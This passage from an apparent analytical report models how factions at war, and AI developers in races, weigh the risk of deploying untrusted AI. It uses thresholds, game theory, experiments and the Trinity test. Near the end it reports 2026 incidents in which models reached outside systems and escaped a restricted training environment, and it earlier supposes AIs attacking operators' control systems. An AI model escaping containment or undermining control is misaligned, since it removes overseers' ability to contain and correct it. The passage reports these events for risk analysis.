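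For the cabinet, however, caution costs far more than in Shulman and Thornley's example, where $400 billion spread over 330 million Americans is about $1,200 each. Refusing the AI raises the country's chance of defeat by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of 2.5 million life-equivalents. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure Shulman and Thornley use, that comes to $350,000 per citizen, nearly 300 times as much. A poorer country would put a lower dollar value on both sides of its decision. Their argument gives a selfish cabinet good reason to pay for more testing, better monitoring or a reliable off switch, but it does not show that the cabinet should accept defeat to avoid a 1 percent risk.

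Even when a selfish cabinet takes safety measures, it takes too few. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 50,000 life-equivalents to the country and 8 million to the world. If a measure that achieved this also delayed the campaign, and the delay lost 100,000 life-equivalents, the cabinet would reject it, though the world's gain would be eighty times that loss.

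Jones reaches a similar conclusion about spending, using Covid-19 as a guide. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output, largely by restricting their own activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a comparable effort looks reasonable. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

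In Jones's paper, "selfish" means only that the living ignore their descendants. Everyone in the model contributes the same amount and the risk depends on the total, so a single decision-maker in effect chooses for the whole population. A country that chose alone would pay for all of its own caution but receive only part of the safety. Jones acknowledges this difference in the conclusion, writing that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities". The calculation therefore supports caution by a population that acts together, but applies much less to a faction that acts against the rest.

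An earlier paper comes closer to the cabinet's choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The rule is to use the AI if the value of life with it, multiplied by the chance of survival, exceeds the value of life without it. If AI made life 25 percent more valuable, for example, people could accept a risk of up to 20 percent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

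The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption when they already have plenty. Jones considers an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent. If it falls faster, as economists often assume, the limit is 4.9 percent, and if it falls faster still, the limit is 1.9 percent. In the last two cases, even infinite consumption would raise the limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because a person can get only so much benefit from consumption and must be alive to get it.

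The limits rise sharply if AI also makes people live longer. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, the 4.9 percent limit rises to 29 percent and the 1.9 percent limit to 26.5 percent. This is because longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This helps to explain the leaders' 56 percent. Ministers who expect only lower salaries after a defeat should be nearly as careful as Jones's well-off consumers, but those who expect to be executed are trading one chance of death against another, so self-interest gives them little reason to hold back.

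Bostrom's simplest model compares 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years if superintelligence arrives safely and cures ageing. On those figures, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance of immediate death is below about 97 percent. If a safe launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33 percent. Bostrom's more cautious models include diminishing returns to long life and time for safety work. He also observes that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. An elderly cabinet that expected its AI to cure ageing as well as win the war might therefore accept a much higher risk than its young conscripts would.

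A selfish decider would thus accept a risk of anywhere from about 2 to 97 percent, depending on what it expects to gain and lose. The amount also depends on what would happen after a refusal. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, shows that Jones's case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Likewise, a country at war has less to gain from the gamble if it can expect a tolerable peace. Self-interest restrains a faction well when defeat is mild and the AI is obviously dangerous, but it restrains a desperate faction poorly. It would not lead any faction to refuse a risk as small as 0.019 percent.

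### When the external cost changes the decision

Expected losses outside the faction can be enormous without changing what the faction does. The following table shows how accepting the AI would change expected losses, in millions of life-equivalents, at four levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Effect on the faction | Effect on everyone | Leaders who equate defeat with catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
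| 0.01% | Saves 2.5 | Saves 0.7 | Accept |
| 1% | Saves 2.0 | Loses 78 | Accept |
| 20% | Loses 7.4 | Loses 1,598 | Accept |
| 60% | Loses 27 | Loses 4,798 | Refuse |

Both the cabinet and a judge who counts everyone would accept a 0.01 percent risk. Outsiders still lose about 1.8 in expectation, partly because some might die and partly because the rival is less likely to win, but the faction gains more than they lose. The outsiders may have a strong claim to compensation. A cabinet that represents its citizens would refuse a 20 percent risk for their sake, and billions of foreigners would benefit even if the cabinet did not consider them.

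A faithful cabinet that ignores the external cost makes the wrong choice for the world only when the risk is between 0.019 and 5.1 percent. If the leaders decide in their own interest, they also accept harmful risks above that range, up to 56 percent. But above 5.1 percent, refusing would be better for their own citizens too, so making the cabinet answer to its voters would be enough, even if it still ignored the harm to foreigners.

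An improvement in safety can leave the world worse off if it moves the risk into the range where only the faction gains. Suppose engineers reduce the AI's chance of causing a catastrophe from 8 to 4 percent. The cabinet would have refused the AI at 8 percent, leaving the world with an expected loss of 1.8. It accepts at 4 percent, which raises the world's expected loss to about 320. Further reductions in risk would then help, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 200 before the world gained from the cabinet's choice.

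The thresholds apply to a yes-or-no choice, but a cabinet usually has more options. It might restrict the AI to drafting plans that officers carry out, or give it direct control of the network. Suppose the restricted version lowers the chance of defeat to 30 percent and carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, while the unrestricted version lowers the chance of defeat to 10 percent and carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The faction's expected loss is 1.55 million life-equivalents with the restricted version and 1.49 million with the unrestricted one, so it removes the restrictions for a gain of about 60,000. The world's expected loss rises from about 9 million to 160 million. Refusal would still be best for the world, but if the cabinet is going to accept anyway, the world is much better off if it keeps the restrictions.

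Whether a real offer would fall in the harmful range depends on a probability nobody knows. The nearest thing to a collective expert opinion is a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a similar question, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

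These figures cover all future AI, not one deployment in one war, so they can't simply substitute for *c*. A single system would normally account for only part of the total risk, but one that runs for months on military networks against its own evaluators' advice may be much riskier than a typical system. Even if it carried only a hundredth of the researchers' median, its risk would be 0.05 percent, which is more than twice the social threshold and far below the private one.

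The difference between the median and the mean also matters when a cabinet combines its evaluators' guesses. Expected losses rise in proportion to *c*, so if the guesses deserve equal weight, the cabinet should use their mean. Suppose three evaluators guess 0.5, 2 and 15 percent. The median is 2 percent, which the faction would accept, but the mean is 5.8 percent, which it should refuse. A minister who dismisses the 15 percent guess as an outlier may be discarding the one that should determine the decision.

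Errors in estimating the risk can also lead a faction to accept, even when every faction is trying to be careful. Shulman and Thornley describe a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, other things equal, the actor most likely to deploy a dangerous AI is the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose the true risk is 8 percent, and five governments in similar wars estimate it at 3, 6, 8, 10 and 13 percent. Their average estimate is correct, and four of them refuse. The one that estimated 3 percent accepts, although it would have refused for its own citizens' sake if it had known the true risk.

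## Adding the rival's choice

A neighbour at war would probably respond to the cabinet's AI by enlisting one of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a similar pattern in the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the danger of the nuclear build-up but each feared falling behind. A faction's best choice may therefore depend on what it expects its rival to do.

### A game between two equal factions

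Two equally strong factions are at war, and each must accept or refuse an untrusted AI without knowing the other's choice. If both refuse, each has a 50 percent chance of defeat. If only one accepts, its chance of defeat falls to 10 percent and the other's rises to 90. If both accept, the advantages cancel and each again has a 50 percent chance of defeat. Each AI has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that strikes both factions. A faction loses 1 point for a defeat and 2 for a catastrophe.

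A faction's payoff is its expected loss with a minus sign. If both refuse, each loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The other losses are:

- Lone accepter: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.29
- Lone refuser: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01
- Both accept: 0.19 × 2 + 0.81 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.785

In the last line, 0.81 is the chance that neither AI causes a catastrophe (0.9 × 0.9). The table gives faction A's payoff first in each cell.

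| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | −0.5, −0.5 | −1.01, −0.29 |
| A accepts | −0.29, −1.01 | −0.785, −0.785 |

A does better by accepting, whether or not B accepts. A gets −0.29 instead of −0.5 if B refuses, and −0.785 instead of −1.01 if B accepts. B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accept and each gets −0.785, although each would have had −0.5 if both had refused.

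The two factions have taken on a 19 percent risk of catastrophe without changing the odds of the war. One of them must lose, and the AI can only affect which one, so any added risk brings no benefit to the two combined. Yet by the formula for a single faction's threshold, each would accept a risk of up to 21 percent if its rival refused and 27 percent if its rival accepted. If both accept and the catastrophe is extinction, the expected number of deaths is about 1.5 billion.

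### How bad catastrophe must be to deter both sides

These factions consider defeat half as bad as catastrophe, and they might behave differently if they feared catastrophe more. Let *C* be the loss from catastrophe, with the other numbers unchanged. Against a rival that refuses, a faction's expected loss is 0.1*C* + 0.09 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses, so it accepts if *C* is below 4.1. Against a rival that accepts, the faction's expected loss is 0.19*C* + 0.405 if it accepts and 0.1*C* + 0.81 if it refuses, so it accepts if *C* is below 4.5.

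Both factions therefore accept when *C* is below 4.1, and both refuse when it is above 4.5. In between, each wants to do whatever the other does. The limit is higher for a faction whose rival has an AI because that faction may well lose the war even with an AI of its own, so some of the catastrophes it risks would happen in wars it would have lost anyway.

Between the two limits, the factions need to trust each other. At *C* = 4.3, a faction loses 0.5 if both refuse and 1.222 if both accept. It should refuse only if it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to refuse. Two factions that both want restraint can therefore end up with two untrusted AIs because neither expects the other to refuse.

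The range is much wider if the two AIs share a flaw. Suppose both factions use copies of one model, and either both copies cause a catastrophe or neither does. The total risk then stays at 10 percent when the second faction accepts. If its rival has accepted, a faction's expected loss is 0.1*C* + 0.45 if it accepts and 0.1*C* + 0.81 if it refuses. The catastrophe term is the same, so the faction accepts however terrible the catastrophe would be. Mutual refusal is still stable when *C* is above 4.1, but so is mutual acceptance. The risks from two models made by different developers would probably fall somewhere between identical and fully independent.

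Tan models AI investment by the United States and China as a contest to move first, to explain why both countries are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts instead that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme.

Counting outsiders even slightly would end the dilemma in the original game. If each faction has 50 million people and the catastrophe is extinction, a *C* of 2 represents the deaths of everyone in the faction. Raising *C* to 4.5 requires counting the equivalent of another 62.5 million deaths. There are 7,950 million people outside each faction, so giving each of them 0.8 percent of a citizen's weight would be enough. Both factions would then refuse, and both would be better off.

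As with a single faction, making the AI safer could undo that restraint. When catastrophe is ten times as bad as defeat, as in the losing country's war, a 10 percent risk deters both sides, and each has an expected loss of 0.5. If engineers reduce the risk to 3 percent, both sides accept it, and each side's expected loss rises to 1.06.

### When one side is losing

Most wars are less evenly matched. Suppose one faction has an 80 percent chance of defeat and the other has a 20 percent chance. If only the weaker faction accepts an AI, its chance of defeat falls to 40 percent. If only the stronger faction accepts one, its chance of defeat falls to 5 percent. If both accept, the chances remain 80 and 20 percent. Each AI again carries a 10 percent risk, and *C* is 2.

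The leading side would not accept first, because accepting alone would raise its expected loss from 0.2 to 0.245. The losing side, however, accepts whether or not its rival does. The leading side then has an expected loss of 0.74 if it refuses and 0.542 if it accepts, so it accepts a weapon it would not have used if its rival had held back. When both accept, the losing side's expected loss is 1.028 instead of 0.8, and the leading side's is 0.542 instead of 0.2.

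If *C* lies between 4.2 and 4.4, the losing side accepts and the leader does not follow. Roussel and colleagues call this pattern "subversion" in their game about racing to superintelligence. The frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard keeps going because it sees a small chance to overtake. They also find the three patterns from the equal game: both states race, both pause, or each would pause if it trusted the other to.

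### Risk from many accepters

If ten factions each accept an AI with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Five percent is just under the 5.1 percent limit that the losing country in the earlier example would accept for its own citizens' sake. Ten governments could therefore each stay within that limit and together expose their citizens to about eight times as much risk.

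Each additional accepter also has slightly less reason to hold back, because it adds less to the total risk. The first adds 5 percentage points and the tenth only about 3, since one of the other nine AIs may already have caused the catastrophe. If all ten AIs shared one flaw, the total would stay at 5 percent. It could exceed 40 percent if the AIs made one another more dangerous, for example by attacking the systems their operators use to control them.

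When more actors could accept the AI's offer, it is also more likely that one of them is reckless. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. In a war, that actor's choice also gives careful governments a reason to do the same.

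### Cutting corners to win

So far the risk from each AI has been fixed, but a government in a hurry can make its AI more dangerous by skipping tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

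A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In this report's terms, enmity is the loss from defeat divided by the loss from catastrophe. It is 0.5 for the two equal factions, 0.1 for the losing country, and about 1 for ministers who expect to be shot. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory.

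In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the extra danger reduces its expected payoff by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The danger therefore rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as capability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

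If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut the most corners. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more risks the closer its nearest rival is. The table applies the formulas for all three cases to a few settings.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
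| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The comparisons between these percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows how to measure μ for a real race. In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

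In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a side's odds of winning by more. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than secrecy in a decisive race. It is safer when luck matters more, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

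One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The example illustrates the model rather than testing it, but a cabinet that overestimates its neighbour's AI could hurry to catch up in the same way.

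Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in a war both sides' systems may be running before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this case as well. In their no-information version, if enmity is 0.9 and safety depends equally on both sides' precautions, each state takes 45 percent less precaution than when only the winner's choices matter, provided it was not already taking every precaution. Each state takes less because safety is now a public good that it partly leaves to its enemy.

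*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. In each round a state can deploy the most powerful version available, deploy a weaker and safer one, or hold off. A laggard usually waits if it has little chance of winning or could live with its rival's victory. A laggard is dangerous when it has high enmity towards its rival and a technology good enough to win with. It then gambles by deploying early. If it catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can compete with a technology it understands better. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

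The losing cabinet fits this description of a dangerous laggard fairly well. Its generals expect defeat within weeks, and its AI has beaten their plans in exercises. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outside powers might reduce the danger by helping such a laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity or dissuading both sides may work better, and in their model lower enmity never raises the risk.

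Safety improvements can backfire in this model too. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides hold back from the most powerful version when each use of it carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk jumps. Once both are using it, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

### Restraint that a rival can see

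In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the prisoner's dilemma used to justify racing to human-level AI, then dispute it. They argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The first objection has limited force for a cabinet that can see which provinces it is about to lose. The second applies directly if the neighbour would learn of the cabinet's choice and could respond.

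In the equal game, suppose a rival can see an acceptance at once and match it before the war is decided. A faction that moves first should then expect −0.785 rather than −0.29. This is worse than the −0.5 it gets by waiting, so neither faction has a reason to move first. With these numbers, moving first is better than waiting only if the chance of winning before the rival can respond is above 58 percent. An AI that worked in secret or won very quickly would therefore be especially destabilising.

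Two papers from 2026 study this kind of restraint between AI companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either pattern can be stable. In one of their numerical examples, the top of this middle range is twice the bottom, so trust matters over a much wider range than the 4.1 to 4.5 of the two-faction game.

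The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society. They find that delays in seeing a rival's progress make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had known that the other would. In a simplified version of the model, this always happens when each firm thinks its rival is too unlikely to be rational. This result is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two concern different kinds of information. A leader can be tempted to cut corners if it knows that a rival is close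 behind, but it can stop more safely if it knows that the rival has stopped.

### What AI developers did in 2026

AI companies compete to develop a technology that some of their leaders and staff consider dangerous. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. One cannot tell from their remarks which game the companies are in, since competitors in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support.

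The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate covers more than Anthropic's systems, and someone who thinks the danger is that high may stay at a leading company hoping to reduce it. The estimate therefore does not mean that he or his employer would accept a 10 percent risk from one product.

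OpenAI, meanwhile, stopped some of its own work twice. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test. The company also had early evidence that a coming model might cross its threshold for critical cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

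On 20 September another research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and described its new safeguards that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

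A company that always did better by racing would not have paused on its own. But the September pause delayed OpenAI by only eleven days, and it had its own reasons to repair its containment, including the danger to its business if another model escaped. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is high enough, a leader gains from slowing briefly even if its rival never does. OpenAI's pause is consistent with that result, but ordinary concern about safety would explain it equally well.

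The pauses offer factions at war some encouragement, because they show that a competitor can stop after a visible warning without a binding promise that its rivals will stop too. But the losing cabinet would lose provinces and perhaps its liberty, which is worse than the loss of customers and investors that a company suffers when it falls behind. The cabinet also has only about ten weeks before the front collapses, so an eleven-day pause would take about a sixth of that time. And OpenAI went back to work after pausing, whereas a cabinet that refuses the AI for good may have to accept defeat.

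The fact that companies keep building AI for money and position does not establish that desperate governments would be even more reckless. Developers also expect their systems to bring large benefits in medicine and science, which may explain part of their willingness to take risks, and an AI that only wins a war offers no such benefits. Governments at war can also hide their choices more easily than companies that sell to the public, and an officer who objects usually cannot resign and talk to a newspaper.

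## Checking the calculation against experiments and wartime decisions

The thresholds for a selfish faction assume that it gives outsiders no weight. In the war example, giving each foreigner just 1 percent of a citizen's weight cuts the cabinet's threshold by more than half. Experiments can test whether people who act for a group ignore everyone else, but the stakes are usually only a few euros. Wartime decisions had stakes on the right scale, but each happened only once, and the people who made them had several motives.

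### Experiments with a bystander

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the two players' choices affect nobody else. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, added an outsider who makes no choices and may lose money if the two players cooperate. This resembles price-fixing, where firms that stop undercutting each other gain at their customers' expense. The players took the outsider into account, and the harm significantly reduced conditional cooperation, which is the willingness to cooperate with someone you expect to do the same.

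Only guilt aversion fitted Engel and Zhurakhovska's results, which ruled out reciprocity, dislike of inequality and a wish to maximise the total payoff. Guilt was strongest when the two players gained at the outsider's expense, as the cabinet would by accepting the AI's help.

A second test is useful because an early draft of the paper drew the opposite conclusion. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) used a similar game and found that the prospect of harming a third party particularly affected guilt-averse women, who cooperated less often regardless of how much they knew about the other player. When cooperation harmed nobody, men and women behaved alike. Concern for bystanders therefore seems to be real but varies between people, and a faction's threshold depends on how much its decision-makers care.

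### Helping one's own side without hurting the other

A faction at war may also want to hurt its enemy. Older experiments on group conflict could not detect this wish, because players could help their own team only by taking money from the other. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated helping from hurting. They put players into teams of three and gave each player ten tokens, worth two units each if kept. A token placed in one pool paid one unit to every member of the player's own team. A token placed in a second pool did the same and also took one unit from every member of the opposing team.

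Both pools cost the giver the same and helped the team equally, so the only reason to choose the harmful one was to hurt the other side. Players gave mostly to the harmless pool, which is evidence against the idea that hostility drives people to fight for their group. They behaved more like Pigou's factory owner, who would burn clean coal if it cost no more. In a later experiment, teams played the game repeatedly, half of them after a period of heightened conflict, and the harmless option still reduced conflict between them.

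People who don't want to hurt rivals may still be indifferent to them. A better test of indifference is whether people hold back when helping their own side means harming the other. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues ran this test with 101 students in Amsterdam, in the first of three experiments in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (2018). Each student belonged to a team of four and had ten tokens, worth €1 each if kept. Each token given to the team paid 50 cents to every member. For about half of the students, it also took 25 cents from each of the four opponents. All students could also give tokens to a shared pool, which paid 25 cents per token to each of the eight players.

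In the harmful version, a player who gives a token loses 50 cents, the three teammates gain a total of €1.50, and the opponents lose a total of €1. These gains and losses cancel out, so a player who valued all eight players equally would have no reason to give. Students gave their team an average of 3.72 tokens when this was harmless and 2.75 when it hurt the opponents. In a second experiment, with 174 students, the averages were 3.56 and 2.74. The harm reduced giving by about a quarter, but students still gave the other three quarters even though it brought no overall gain.

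The average combines two groups that behaved differently. In both experiments, students whose earlier choices had marked them as prosocial gave less when giving would hurt the other team, while those classed as self-interested gave about the same either way. The calculation assumes that people are indifferent to this harm, which fits the self-interested students well but the prosocial students badly.

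The third experiment offered 169 students all the options at once, with €10 each to divide. On average they kept €4.04, gave €2.94 to their team's harmless pool, €2.11 to the shared pool, and €0.91 to the team pool that hurt opponents. Only 8 percent gave more to the harmful pool than to the harmless one. For some students, the shared pool was especially productive, turning each euro into €3.20 spread over everyone, compared with €2 for the team's own pool. Even so, the prosocial students didn't shift money away from their team.

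These students avoided harming outsiders but made little effort to benefit them. Some cabinet ministers may therefore hesitate to accept the AI if they think of doing so as exposing foreigners to danger. But if they think of refusing it as making their own country worse off to make the rest of the world safer, the experiments suggest that few of them will feel obliged to refuse.

Refusal may also feel like helping the enemy, which people strongly resist. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, Gershon and Fridman (2022) recruited 797 Americans and 393 Britons who had taken sides on abortion, gun control or party politics. The researchers planned to donate money to organisations on both sides. Some participants had to choose between adding $1 to the opponents' donation and removing $1 from their own side's. Almost three-quarters of them took the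 dollar from their own side.

Participants did not choose this way to benefit their cause, since they tended to believe that their own side spent money more effectively. In a follow-up with 268 Americans, participants on average would have let their own side lose $3.85 rather than give the opponents $1, and 28 percent would have given up their side's entire $10. When other participants could either add $1 to their own side's donation or remove $1 from the opponents', 72.5 percent helped their own side, much as Halevy's players had. Gershon and Fridman conclude that people are protecting their identity, since helping the opponents feels like a betrayal. When the researchers changed what participants believed was normal on their own side, the share willing to help the opponents rose from 39 to 58 percent.

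A cabinet would not sacrifice its own citizens as lightly as people give up a dollar of someone else's donation. But suppose it is spiteful enough to value ten enemy losses as much as saving one citizen's life, and the enemy has 120 million people. In the worked example of a country of 50 million, this raises the cabinet's threshold from 5.1 to 6.9 percent. If the cabinet also gives everyone in the other countries 1 percent of a citizen's weight, the threshold falls to 2.2 percent, because these bystanders are so numerous that a little concern for them outweighs considerable spite towards the enemy.

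Fear of another group may do more than spite to make people cooperate with their own. Weisel and Zultan found that people cooperate more within their group when another group threatens it, but not when they have the opportunity to harm the other group. People also cooperated less when they saw the same threat as aimed at each member separately rather than at the group. A government that wants its officers to accept a dangerous AI therefore has reason to describe defeat as a danger to the nation as a whole, and it may believe its own description.

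None of these experiments comes close to the cabinet's situation. The participants decided alone, while a cabinet deliberates as a group. A 2003 meta-analysis by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally play such games more competitively than individuals. The harm in the experiments was also certain and fell on a few people, whereas an AI catastrophe might never happen and would have too many victims to imagine.

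People's concern rarely grows in proportion to the number of victims. A minister who would give up a lot to spare four foreigners may not give up two billion times as much to spare 8 billion. If the cabinet's concern for the whole outside world is no greater than its concern for 5 million of its own citizens, its threshold falls only from 5.1 to 4.6 percent. So although the experiments suggest that complete indifference is uncommon, a faction might still behave almost as if it were indifferent.

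### Three reasons for accepting the same risk

A faction that cares about outsiders may still endanger the world because it underestimates the danger or believes that its enemy's victory would be worse for everyone. Suppose three cabinets in the position of the worked example each receive an offer of help from an AI with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction.

The indifferent cabinet knows the risk but counts only its own citizens, so it accepts any risk below 5.1 percent. The misinformed cabinet counts everyone equally, but its evaluators put the risk at 0.01 percent, which is below the social threshold of 0.019 percent. The frightened cabinet also counts everyone and knows the true risk, but it believes the enemy's victory would do the world 160 million life-equivalents of harm rather than 3 million, which raises the social threshold to 1 percent.

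All three cabinets accept, so their decisions alone don't show how they differ. Making the indifferent cabinet pay for the danger to foreigners would correct its decision. The misinformed cabinet needs better tests of its AI, and the frightened one needs better intelligence about its enemy. Records of real wartime decisions sometimes show what the decision-makers knew and feared, which makes these explanations easier to separate.

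### The atmosphere and the Trinity test

In 1942, physicists studying nuclear weapons at Berkeley worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the reaction consumed the atmosphere.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Robert Oppenheimer then took a train to see Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, and discussed the problem with him at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that experiments were needed to confirm that no runaway reaction could occur. Hans Bethe estimated that the chance of one was very low, but nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s, years after the Trinity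 test of July 1945.

The fullest surviving calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the test. In report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air gains energy with how fast it loses it. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release up to 17.7 million electronvolts per reaction, while electrons in the air lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. A reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

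Because the fusion rate was unknown, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, even at low energies, where their electric charges would normally keep them apart. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. A value below 1 would have meant the fire could spread. The lowest value they found was about 1.6, so the air would still lose more energy than it gained. That value required a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun and far beyond any bomb then planned.

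A factor of 1.6, even one calculated under pessimistic assumptions, is a narrow margin when life on Earth depends on it. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Later measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

In a much-repeated story, Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote this in 1959, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about one-ninth as large and probably a slip. When a 1975 article revived the story, Bethe replied that there was "no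 chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

In Buck's article, Compton also says it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If the report is accurate, Compton cared a good deal about outsiders. His limit was about sixty times stricter than the social threshold in the war example. For the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, while the Second World War killed about 30,000 people a day. Even a judge who counted everyone then alive could have accepted that risk for a bomb expected to shorten the war by a day.

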